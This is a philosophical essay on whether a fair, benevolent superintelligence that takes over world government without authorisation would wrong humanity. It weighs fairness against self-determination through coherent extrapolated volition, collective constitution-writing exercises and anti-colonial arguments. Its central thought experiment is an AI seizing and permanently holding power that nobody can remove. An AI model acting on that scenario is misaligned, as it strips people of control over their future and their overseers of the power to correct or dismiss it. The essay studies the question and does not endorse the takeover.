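# Fairness and self-determination: whether a fair, benevolent outside ruler would still wrong humanity

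## Two complaints about who sets an AI's values, and a case that separates them

A very powerful AI will act on some set of values, and someone or something has to choose them. That value-setter could be the company that builds the AI, a government, a procedure such as a worldwide vote, or the AI itself. People object to handing over this choice for two reasons. Some worry that the value-setter will favour certain people over others. Some think the choice belongs to humanity, so even a perfectly impartial value-setter would have no right to make it. The two objections usually apply together, since nearly any value-setter one can think of would be both biased and uninvited.

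A case in which the value-setter is uninvited but impartial separates the two complaints. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, and the AI takes over the government of the world without bloodshed or taking anyone's property. It is well informed and benevolent. It weighs everyone's interests equally, and its builders get no more from it than anyone else does. Its laws are public, its courts hear appeals, and people live longer and better under its rule. But nobody authorised it to rule, and nobody can remove it. Does it wrong the people it rules?

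The benevolent ruler is an outsider so that its rule doesn't make humans politically unequal to one another. If one citizen made himself king, he would hold all the political power and his neighbours none, which looks unfair however well he used it. Under an AI from outside the human population, all humans would equally have no power. If people also have an interest in ruling themselves, a ruler that served all their interests would have to step down. The case therefore stipulates that the ruler serves people well in every respect except self-rule, and the question is whether that exception matters.

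### The two complaints

The fairness complaint is that whoever sets an AI's values gives some people's interests, views or votes more weight than they are due. The self-determination complaint is that people no longer decide their common future themselves, however well someone else decides it for them. An arrangement can be fair or unfair, and self-chosen or imposed, and human politics has examples of all four combinations.

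| | Self-chosen | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | A central bank that sets interest rates under a mandate the legislature can revoke | Google and Apple's protocol for Covid-19 contact tracing, if they struck the right balance |
| **Unfair** | White voters in each US state deciding whether to allow slavery | A private company's risk scores in US bail decisions |

Central banks are unelected and know far more about money than most voters do. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this kind of delegation still works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the institution, judge its performance and take the power back.

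The contact-tracing example comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Early in the pandemic, tracing apps looked most useful where health workers could combine them with manual tracing, but combining them could have created a central database of who had met whom. Apps on Android and iPhones could only work properly through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple controlled, and the two firms chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed manual tracing. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) sets aside whether the firms weighed privacy against public health correctly, and objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision instead. The same objection applies to the test case, though the firms' imposition was much milder because legislatures could still have stepped in.

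Lazar also gives the bail example. Northpointe, a private company, sold courts an algorithm called COMPAS that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and reporters at ProPublica concluded in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. Whether they were right depends partly on which measure of fairness one uses. But the company's choice of measure was then applied to thousands of cases in many jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have had that reach without going through legislatures and courts.

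The slavery example fits its cell least well. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligence should value, imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some of them would be horrified that federal law had overruled the whites in each state voting for themselves. The earlier arrangement was self-chosen for those white voters but imposed on the people they enslaved. A cleaner case would be a minority that votes, loses, and is treated unfairly. The slavery case does show that the two complaints cannot be wholly independent, because when an unfair procedure gives some people's votes no weight, those people no longer take part in the choice.

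The benevolent outside ruler is fair but imposed, so only one of the two complaints applies to it. Someone who cares only about fairness should have no objection, because everyone's interests count equally and no human has a larger vote than any other. Someone who holds the self-determination complaint should object because people aren't deciding for themselves, which is equally true under a ruler that favors its friends. Readers can use this case to test their own objection. If it disappears once they learn that the ruler weighs everyone equally, it was about fairness. If some of it remains, fairer procedures for choosing values will not remove that part unless they also leave the decisions to people.

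Lazar draws much the same line by asking what someone uses power for, how they use it, and who they are. Fair outcomes fall under the first question. Even if engineers fixed the hallucinations, prejudices and safety problems of AI systems, he would still object to letting them govern, mainly because he doubts that they could ever have proper authority. He describes collective self-determination as enough people actually shaping the world in accordance with their values, and rule by an AI seems very unlikely to meet that description.

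The "how" question is easy to confuse with the "who" question. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even an AI that correctly predicted every reaction to its decisions would lack legitimacy, because it would impose results by opaque reasoning and without due process. This is a serious objection to many imaginable AI rulers, but a ruler could in principle meet it by publishing its rules, giving reasons and hearing appeals, which is why the test case includes public laws and courts. (Rost doubts that people could follow a superintelligence's reasons at all. The test case assumes they can.) The objection in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is harder for a ruler to meet by behaving better. The paper claims that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals, and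 that authorisation would stop being conditional under a superintelligence because nobody could resist its judgment.

### Indirect normativity and coherent extrapolated volition

One response is indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people may be wrong about what they want, what is good for them or what is right, so it makes sense to hand some of the intellectual work to a machine that is better at it. One version would tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. An AI that did this perfectly could be a pure example of the benevolent outside ruler, because nothing in the procedure refers to what any human has decided. The approach also does not remove the value-setter, because somebody still has to pick the procedure.

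Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the version that refers to human wishes. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B, and a helpful friend would attend to his volition. An AI following CEV would work out everyone's volition in this way and act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example that nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. People still discuss the proposal,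 and LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists new posts from April 2026.

### How the case for CEV runs the complaints together

Yudkowsky's paper gives seven motives for CEV, under separate headings. Four are about outcomes: CEV is meant to protect humans, their future and the better side of their nature; to leave room for moral growth; to keep humankind from spending eternity wishing the programmers had done something else; and to help people. A fifth is about keeping the peace, since people have less reason to fight over an AI that takes its direction from everyone. The other two are about who is in charge.

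Under the heading "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind", Yudkowsky makes the fairness complaint. He writes that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He then considers Dennis, who thinks it only fair that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky answers that people may recommend general principles but may not put their own names in them, and a principle without names will not give the world to Dennis. The heading itself suggests the self-determination complaint, because a hijacker who flies the passengers where they were already going has still hijacked the plane.

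This is a good argument against Dennis and against programmers who want to be in his position, but it has no force against the benevolent outside ruler. Programmers who installed such a ruler and kept no special influence over it would have no more say in how it governs than anyone else, and its principles don't single anyone out by name. If hijacking meant only taking more than one's share, installing this ruler would not be hijacking.

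A remark later in the paper may explain why a fairness argument appears under that heading. Asked whether CEV might trample a minority's rights, Yudkowsky replies that either humanity has the power of determination or the programmers do. If those are the only two options, every departure from self-rule also divides power unequally, so one argument covers both complaints. The test case adds a third option, in which neither humanity nor the programmers decide.

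He does state the self-determination complaint separately, a few pages after the passage on hijacking, under the heading "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". There he says one advantage of CEV is that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". He uses "humane" to mean what human beings, at their best, wish they were, so this god is very close to the benevolent outside ruler, and he thinks its goodness does not fully answer the complaint. He doesn't think the complaint is overwhelming, though. He calls avoiding the external god a philosophical advantage, and adds in brackets that having one would be better than being dead.

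He thinks CEV avoids the external god because it would gradually turn into direct voting, as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the AI would act on its prediction of what people would want, and people's present decisions would be only one input. In a question he answers in the paper, Samantha Atkins objects that the AI would still be an alien gift, a solution from outside humanity, when humanity could be growing into the ability to solve its own problems. Yudkowsky answers that CEV is meant to give humanity breathing space to grow up, and that since the programmers and their donors are human and intended to fix things, this is humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". The point about breathing space has some force, because a temporary ruler is easier to accept than a permanent one. The point about the programmers being human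 seems weak, because by the same reasoning a military coup would count as a country governing itself, since the officers are citizens.

The Arbital account is now framed mostly in terms of fairness. Its recurring question is what someone building a superintelligence should do if they are trying not to be "a jerk", and its answer is to extrapolate everyone alive, with equal weight. That includes very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, on the ground that it would be worse to ignore the powerless. This is hard to fault as a matter of fairness, but a tribe that has never heard of AI has not authorised one, and its members have not decided anything just because the calculation gives them equal weight.

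### What the test case can and cannot show

The case works best as one half of a pair. Take the same AI, with the same laws and the same results, and suppose that humanity freely chose it and can dismiss it. If the unchosen ruler seems worse than the chosen one, the difference cannot come from how well either of them governs. It has to come from the missing authorisation, or the missing power of removal, or both. (These can separate, as when a people votes in a ruler it can never vote out.)

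It is hard to believe a stipulation that a ruler is perfectly benevolent, and that disbelief can affect a reader's verdict. Lazar's chapter, for example, supposes that the technical problems are solved, but ends by comparing rule by AI to rule by a "benevolent but capricious human dictator". Caprice is a fault in how someone governs, so a reader who objects to that dictator may be objecting to the caprice. Lazar also argues that handing over power would endanger people's liberty because AI systems are hard to predict. That is a good reason to distrust real systems, but it doesn't apply to a ruler that is reliable by stipulation. The stipulated benefits can also distort the verdict in the ruler's favor. Someone impressed by the longer lives and prompt courts may fail to notice an objection that they would feel at once if the ruler were merely competent.

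A rough check is to imagine growing steadily more certain that the ruler is good. If the objection fades towards nothing as certainty grows, it was distrust. If some of it remains, that part may be the self-determination complaint, though people are not very good at reporting how they would feel about things they cannot really imagine.

The case doesn't show how serious the complaint is, either. Lazar allows that the good an AI does might override the objections to its power, and Yudkowsky would choose the humane external god over extinction. Both can say this without withdrawing the complaint. The complaint also assumes that humanity can act jointly, which not everyone accepts. Humanity would have to be what Lazar calls a group, with some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, and not just an aggregate like the users of Facebook.

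## The fairness complaint and what would satisfy it

We assume that the benevolent outside ruler is fair. But people want several different things when they ask whoever sets the values to be fair, and that assumption may not cover them all.

Unfair values would be worse in an AI than in any one official because one choice would affect every case, as with the COMPAS bail scores. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the example of self-driving cars that protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Some human drivers do the same, but pedestrians meet a mixture of drivers, so their risk depends partly on luck. Once most cars run the same software, pedestrians face that risk routinely. A superintelligence that slightly favoured the rich, or one religion, would do so in every country for as long as it ruled, and the people it disadvantaged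 could not escape by moving.

This can happen even if nobody is greedy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that an AI built to add up everyone's preferences needs someone to decide how to weigh and compare them, and that a small group could end up deciding this for all of humanity.

The complaint could be a demand that everyone's interests get equal weight. Philosophers who follow John Broome, such as Wintein and Heilmann in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, analyse fairness as satisfying people's competing claims in proportion to their strength. Equal weight can therefore mean unequal shares, since a person who will die without a drug has a stronger claim to it than a person with a headache. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery at least gives them equal chances. In a case due to Frances Kamm, a rescuer can save one person, or save a different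 person and also cure a sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, defend flipping a coin, because choosing on the basis of the sore throat would deprive the first person of a 50% chance of living.

A separate demand is that the value-setter should not favour one contested moral outlook. A utilitarian AI could count everyone's happiness equally and still overrule a community that thinks duty to God matters more than happiness. It would be counting that community's interests only as utilitarians understand them, and the community rejects that understanding.

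People may also demand a process whose terms everyone could accept. How much this requires depends on what "could accept" means. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes a contract as something self-interested people opt into because each expects it to be better than their best alternative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a stricter standard, on which an AI's principles need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. The stricter standard seems closer to fairness, because people with terrible alternatives will accept almost any contract.

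### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Much of the work on fairness in AI alignment starts from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel asks what would follow if someone found the true moral theory and wanted to build it into an AI. He doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, since each is either too vague or has implications that almost nobody can believe. But his main argument applies even if someone is rightly certain of the true theory. That person could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, which John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building the theory into a powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair,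 whatever they believe about the foundations of morality.

He suggests three ways to look for them. One is to find principles that people already endorse for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods and services settle more but have less support.

Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, and perhaps priority for the worst-off. When Google DeepMind (2023) tested a version of this, participants behind the veil were more likely to pick an AI that helped the most disadvantaged.

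The remaining way is to combine people's views or let them vote. Gabriel counts coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal of this kind. Theorems, starting with Kenneth Arrow's, show that every rule for combining individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking violates some condition that looks mild.

Two of Gabriel's remarks go beyond fairness. He tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would want opportunities for human control, partly because they value their own autonomy. He also says that a vote can show both that a principle is justified and that people have actively endorsed it, which makes it binding in a way it otherwise would not be. Both remarks are about who decides, and someone could accept the rest of his argument without them.

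In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the argument into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that the usual standards, that an AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved and ignore the need to justify an AI's actions to everyone they affect. For example, an assistant that writes a misleading letter for its user follows the user's intentions perfectly but gives the recipient's claims too little weight.

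Treating claims fairly requires some view of how strong each claim is, and people disagree about that too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which contains an earlier form of the account, looks for the answer in principles that come out of fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. *A Matter of Principle?* says an AI should align with the products of fair processes. On both accounts, the demand to weigh people's claims fairly becomes a demand for a fair process.

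### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project tried to run such a process. They asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, though the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on short statements on the online platform Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

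The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. A clustering method sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. A statement with 90% support in both groups would score 0.81, while one with 95% in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.38. A large group therefore could not outvote a small one. The researchers kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

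The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, and the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics.

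This was a fairly good attempt at fairness, at least within its sample. It avoided favouring a contested outlook mainly by leaving out contested statements, since any statement that divided the groups scored low. The disagreements could still return later, because the constitution included no guidance on what the model should do when its principles conflicted. The researchers also list many choices they made themselves, including whom to ask, where to put the cut-off, and what counted as irrelevant. For instance, they dropped the statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything.

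Later exercises have reached more countries. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The company turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, it adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions asking 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that publishing such a document lets the public see what a company is trying to do and respond.

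OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That phrase seems too strong for a process in which the company makes the final decision. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments, which would come closer to keeping humanity in control.

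### Does public input make an AI's values legitimate?

Schuster and Kilov think even much better versions of Anthropic's exercise would not give people enough reason to accept what the AI then does. Their fairly low standard is that someone who disagrees with a decision should have either good reason to believe it is morally correct, as a patient might trust a surgeon, or good political reason to accept it, as voters accept losing an election.

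Schuster and Kilov argue that training an AI on the public's moral judgments doesn't supply the moral reason. Engineers can test a face-recognition system on photographs of known people, but they have no similar way to check a verdict on a disputed moral question, and most people may be wrong in the same direction. Training on these judgments doesn't supply the political reason either, because participants can't tell what policy their answers will produce. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public that deliberates and votes on principles for an AI that advises judges on sentencing. After training, the AI recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. The voters chose the principles but could not have foreseen this application, and they may never fully learn how the AI arrived at it.

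They conclude that reasonable moral disagreement is still an open problem for AI safety. They suggest treating AI systems more like unelected officials, with indirect democratic oversight and a duty to give reasons that people can contest. They think neither safeguard would be enough alone.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that Schuster and Kilov have confused choosing values with putting them into a machine. Methods like constitutional AI do the second, and they work equally well whether the public or a panel of experts chose the values. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the sentencing example, in which the public has already chosen the values and the trouble starts when engineers put them into the machine.

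Steingrüber and Baum are more interested in why the public, rather than moral experts, should choose an AI's rules. If people knew the moral truth, they could justify the rules by showing that they were correct. Without that knowledge, there is what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap, which democratic procedures are supposed to fill. They think the most promising argument for these procedures is about coercion. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, whoever set its values may be coercing its user, but only if the user can't easily buy meat elsewhere.

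For this argument to work, a defender of democratic alignment has to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not deal with it themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. A democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions that someone may reject, such as the equality of votes. Experts might also prevent the coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several differently aligned AIs. Steingrüber and Baum end up favouring a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

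A single AI that governs the world is the extreme case of such a monopoly, so the experts' easy way out is not available. But if the ruler knew the moral truth and could prove it, there would be no justificatory gap, and this reason for involving the public would disappear. Gabriel would still object, because he thinks people could reasonably continue to disagree with the ruler.

### How the benevolent outside ruler does on each demand

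The ruler gives everyone's interests equal weight by stipulation, although some philosophers think that having no say is itself a kind of unfairness.

It is harder for the ruler to avoid relying on a contested moral outlook. People live better under this ruler, but "better" needs a standard, and any standard detailed enough to govern by will be rejected by some reasonable people. The ruler could survey every person on Earth, in their own language and with time to think and argue, and then govern by whatever principles they share. Where they disagree, it could often let communities follow their own principles.

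Some questions need a single answer, though. Schuster and Kilov mention whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list, and a shared list can have only one rule about that. The ruler could choose between the rival answers by lottery, weighting each by how many people support it. This would be an odd way to make law, since it could select an answer that only 5% of people like, and the ruler would have to decide which answers were too cruel to include. But the losers could hardly complain that the ruler had favoured someone else's outlook over theirs.

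On the weaker reading of terms that all could accept, the ruler does well, because everyone is better off than before, though nobody had the chance to opt out. On the stricter reading, the ruler could work out which laws nobody could reasonably reject and adopt those, but people might still reject the term that says the ruler governs. If they reject it because they think the ruler favours others, they are mistaken, since the ruler is fair. But someone who rejects it because they want a part in deciding has a complaint that the ruler could not meet by treating people differently. This is the self-determination complaint, even if one also calls it a failure of fairness. The same applies to Gabriel's guess that people behind the veil of ignorance would want human control.

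The ruler could add a question to its survey about whether it should go on ruling. If it would step down when enough people said no, people could remove it, and it would no longer be the ruler in the test case. If it would stay regardless, their answers would only be advice, like their answers to the rest of the survey. The ruler might follow those answers far more faithfully than OpenAI followed its participants' rankings, but it would still choose the questions, set the odds in the lottery, and decide whether to ask again next year.

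## The anti-colonial claim that good government does not replace self-government

People under colonial rule often heard that foreigners governed them well, or at least better than they would govern themselves. The best-known reply is that good government is no substitute for self-government. The politicians who used this reply meant different things by it, and some of those would not count against a benevolent outside ruler, even though the reply sounds like a summary of the self-determination complaint.

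### Where the saying comes from

The wording goes back at least to a speech about Ireland by Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the leader of the British Liberal Party. He told an audience at Stirling on 23 November 1905 that "good government can never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". Spender prints the passage in *The Life of the Right Hon. Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, G.C.B*. The Unionist government of the day had reformed Irish local government and helped tenants buy land, but it opposed Home Rule, which meant a parliament in Dublin. Campbell-Bannerman supported Home Rule, but his immediate purpose was to warn Irish nationalists that it would not come first in the next Parliament. The speech mostly recommended patience. He advised them to accept administrative improvements in the meantime, provided these led up to self-government, and he used the line about good government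 to explain that condition.

QuoteWise's *Self-government is better than good government* attributes the shorter version in its title to him but gives no source, so the attribution is doubtful. The shorter version also implies that people who can't have both should choose self-government. In the sentence he actually spoke, he claimed that good government is no substitute for self-government. That means people who have only good government still lack something, but it doesn't rank the two. People might therefore sensibly put up with good government for a while, as he advised.

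A year later, when Campbell-Bannerman was prime minister, Dadabhai Naoroji made the line the theme of his presidential address to the Indian National Congress in Calcutta. According to a press report, *India. National Congress*, he asked 10,000 people how an "economically evil" and unconstitutional government could replace self-government when even a good one could not, so he was not conceding that the British governed India well.

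The Spectator's *Self-Government for India* (1906) answered him within days. The magazine accepted the principle for Anglo-Saxons and most Europeans but denied it for Asians, who it thought had flourished only under absolute rulers. It claimed that British rule in India had the advantages of autocracy without the usual corruption, because a democratic government in London controlled it. It was also certain that the Indian masses would vote against representative government if it were fully explained to them, though it did not suggest holding the vote. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on the same kind of reasoning about what people would choose if they understood more.

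The short form "good government is no substitute for self-government" is often attributed to Gandhi, sometimes with a citation to the 2 September 1920 issue of his newspaper *Young India*. Popik, in *Good government is no substitute for self-government*, found a 2024 social media post that attributed it to Gandhi without giving a source. Both the wording and the date are uncertain.

Gandhi's documented view is more demanding than the slogan, because he would have objected even to an Indian government that behaved like the British one. In *Hind Swaraj* (usually dated 1909, though he later recalled writing it in 1908), he answered Indian revolutionaries who wanted to drive the British out by force. He complained that they wanted English rule without the Englishman. In a later remark, collected in *Political Self-Government*, he said that Europe had the same disease as India even though Europeans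 governed themselves, and that no mere transfer of political power would satisfy him.

Manuel Quezon put the claim more rudely. He led the campaign for Philippine independence from the United States, which had taken the country from Spain in 1898. In *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, Quezon (1939) told students that he still preferred "a government run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by any foreigner". He explained that he had first said it about Americans because Governor-General Leonard Wood was trying to undo an earlier governor's policy of letting Filipinos run the country.

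Quezon's original words are less certain. *Remembering Quezon*, by the columnist Manuel L. Quezon III (writing as mlq3, 2007), gives a version from about 1922 that includes a reason: however bad a Filipino government was, it might be improved. Silva, in *No, Quezon Didn't Wish for Hell*, regards this reason as the whole point, though Silva words it differently ("we can always change it"). Quezon left the reason out when he quoted himself in 1939. A writer in Panay News places the saying in a 1910 speech to the US Congress, which can't be right if Quezon was answering Wood, who became governor-general in 1921.

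*Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) quotes the stated aims of the American occupation of the Philippines, which were the prosperity and happiness of the Philippine people and an enlightened system of government. The journalist Nicholas Roosevelt defended the American record in *Cry for Philippine Independence Is Raised by Scheming Politicians, Demonstrates Roosevelt* (1926). He wrote that fewer than 4% of officials in the islands were American and that Filipinos fully controlled local government. But he also wrote that nearly two-thirds of the people could not read, that they spoke 87 languages and dialects, and that the United States held the islands in trust for all of them, "not for the politicians alone".

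This argument has some merit, since a small elite can misuse independence. But the trustee also decided when the trust would end. After 28 years, Roosevelt listed roads, farm schools and new plantations among the unfinished work, and he mentioned that Americans needed the islands' products.

Kwame Nkrumah, who led the British colony of the Gold Coast to independence as Ghana, seemed the most willing to accept bad government for the sake of self-government. Timothy (1955), in *Kwame Nkrumah*, records that the newspaper Nkrumah founded in 1948 had the motto "We prefer Self-government with danger, to servitude in tranquility", which is close to a Latin saying that Rousseau and Jefferson had both quoted. On a visit to Liberia, Nkrumah said it was better to be free to manage or mismanage one's own affairs than to be free to do neither. But Nkrumah (1953), in *Motion of Destiny*, told the Gold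 Coast legislature that self-government was "not an end in itself" but a means to a good life for everyone.

These men also differed on what self-government meant. Campbell-Bannerman wanted the people to govern through representatives. Quezon's sentence requires only that the rulers be Filipino, so a Filipino dictator would satisfy it. The writer in Panay News remarks that some who suffered under Ferdinand Marcos's martial law in the 1970s no longer agree with Quezon. A benevolent outside ruler would provide neither kind of self-government, because it is not one of the people it governs and does not answer to them.

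### Ruling people until they are ready

The main liberal defence of empire was that foreign rule would prepare people to govern themselves. Its best-known advocate was John Stuart Mill, who spent his career in the East India Company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism*, Mill believed that people become capable of self-government only at a certain stage of civilisation. He thought "savages" were too fond of freedom to govern themselves, while serfs and slaves were so used to obeying that they had stopped thinking for themselves. In his view, a more advanced nation could rule such people despotically, so long as it aimed to improve them and eventually make them self-governing.

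In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill gave four reasons why foreigners tend to govern dependencies badly. They don't know local conditions. They have little sympathy with people whose language, customs and religion they don't share. Even when they try to be fair, they tend to believe their own countrymen in a dispute. And most of the countrymen who go out to a colony want to get rich quickly. Mill proposed keeping Parliament out of the details and leaving government to trained administrators on fixed salaries, who would know the country and have no stake in exploiting it. The Stanford entry's objection is that he could not explain what would keep the administrators good when the people they governed had no power over them.

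After the First World War, the League of Nations tried to provide some outside supervision. Under its "mandates", Britain, France and several other powers governed former German and Ottoman territories as a "sacred trust" for peoples supposedly not yet able to stand by themselves. A Permanent Mandates Commission set standards for good rule, required annual reports, and investigated and publicised abuses. Stilz notes that its members were often former colonial administrators. Inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about.

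The United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system after 1945. The UN sent missions to visit the territories, and its Charter named self-government or independence as the goal. Supervision improved, but the ruling power still answered to other governments. Although the people it ruled could complain about it, they had no power to dismiss it.

Colonized peoples also could not decide when they were ready for self-government. George Padmore, a Trinidadian writer who advised Nkrumah, describes five stages through which British colonies passed on the way to self-government. In *Gold Coast Revolution*, he calls the first and longest stage "a form of benevolent dictatorship" under a governor. In his 1953 speech, Nkrumah rejected the idea that anyone else could certify a people as prepared, asking, "For who but a people themselves can say when they are prepared?" The only test of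 readiness he would accept was a people's willingness to take on the responsibility of governing themselves.

The UN General Assembly took his side on 14 December 1960, when it adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. Its third paragraph declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

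It is unclear how much this rules out. A pretext is an insincere excuse, so the Assembly may only have been accusing the colonial powers of hiding their real motives. The word "never" suggests a stronger view, that even an honest and correct judgment that a people was unprepared would not justify delaying its independence. The resolution's first paragraph doesn't settle the matter, because it condemns alien "subjugation, domination and exploitation" together, and a benevolent outside ruler would not exploit anyone.

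### What is left if the ruler is good

The saying can express three arguments: that foreign rulers are never actually benevolent, that people develop their abilities only by governing themselves, and that rule by outsiders is wrong even when they rule well. Most of the speakers made more than one of these arguments.

Naoroji mainly denied that British rule was benevolent. Quezon did the same with American rule for much of his 1939 speech. Right after repeating that he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans, he denied that any foreign government could ever be run like heaven. He pointed out that under American rule a tenant who left a landlord while still in debt could go to prison, and that the army had put people in concentration camps in Batangas. Mill's four reasons help to explain why such abuses keep happening. Denying that foreign rule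 is benevolent may be enough to answer the case for actual empires.

The argument that outsiders govern badly has no force against the benevolent outside ruler, which knows local conditions, has no countrymen to favour and makes no money from the arrangement. Real rulers may well be unable to stay good for long without answering to the people they rule, but the ruler in the test case is stipulated to stay good.

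The reason attached to the 1922 version of Quezon's saying is likewise weaker when the government is reliably good. Being able to improve a bad government is valuable because governments are often bad, and a reliably good one would need much less improving. If Silva is right that this was Quezon's whole point, the saying is about getting good government in the long run, and Quezon thought Filipinos were more likely to achieve it.

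The argument that people develop their ability to govern by governing themselves is harder to dismiss. In a 1925 interview, which mlq3 also quotes, Quezon said that America had taught Filipinos much of the art of government. But he said they could master it only by practice, as in medicine or music, and would learn from their mistakes.

Mill had made the same argument much more fully, in the book that also discusses how to govern dependencies. He argued that people under a perfectly good despot who saw and managed everything would have no part in deciding their common affairs, and so no practical reason to think about them. A few might still study politics as a pastime, but everyone else's intelligence would shrink along with the range of things they could act on. Their public feeling would shrink too, because people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it. Mill concluded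 that in any fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because people relax under it. He could still defend British rule in India because he regarded its people as not yet advanced and despotism there as a temporary stage.

On this view a better ruler makes things worse, so Mill's objection would not weaken as one grew more certain of the ruler's goodness. But his objection concerns what happens to people's characters, which makes it different from the self-determination complaint.

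Whether it applies to the test case depends on how people acquire these powers. The ruler is stipulated to serve people well in every respect except self-rule, so it must also develop their abilities. It could let towns, schools and workplaces run themselves and make real mistakes. Mill himself thought that sitting on juries and holding parish offices educated people. But political judgment may require having the last word on something that matters, just as learning to fly requires more than practice in a simulator. If so, the stipulation cannot be met, because no ruler could keep the last word and also develop political judgment in the people it ruled.

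Mill argued that a despot who allows a free press and open debate must eventually either give way to the public or show people that their debate doesn't affect his decisions. A ruler that surveys people about whether it should go on ruling faces a similar choice.

Even where the argument from development works, it supports less than the anti-colonial politicians wanted. Roosevelt also thought that Filipinos had to develop before they could govern themselves, and he concluded that the Americans should stay and teach them. The argument counts against permanent rule, but it can support much temporary rule. It would also fail if the ruler found another activity that developed people equally well.

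The remaining claim is that rule by others is wrong even when they rule well. Nkrumah's question about who can say when a people is prepared shows how this claim differs from doubt about what outsiders know. He may have meant that outsiders can't know, but a well-informed ruler could, and might even predict a people's success at governing itself more accurately than they could. Or he may have meant that outsiders have no right to decide, whatever they know, in which case better information would not help the ruler.

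Stilz makes a similar point by distinguishing "takers" of institutions, who benefit from them, from "makers", who create them together. A good colonial government could satisfy people as takers and still deny them any part as makers. She expects most readers to find benevolent colonialism objectionable, but admits that a committed instrumentalist, who judges governments only by how well they protect people's rights and interests, may not.

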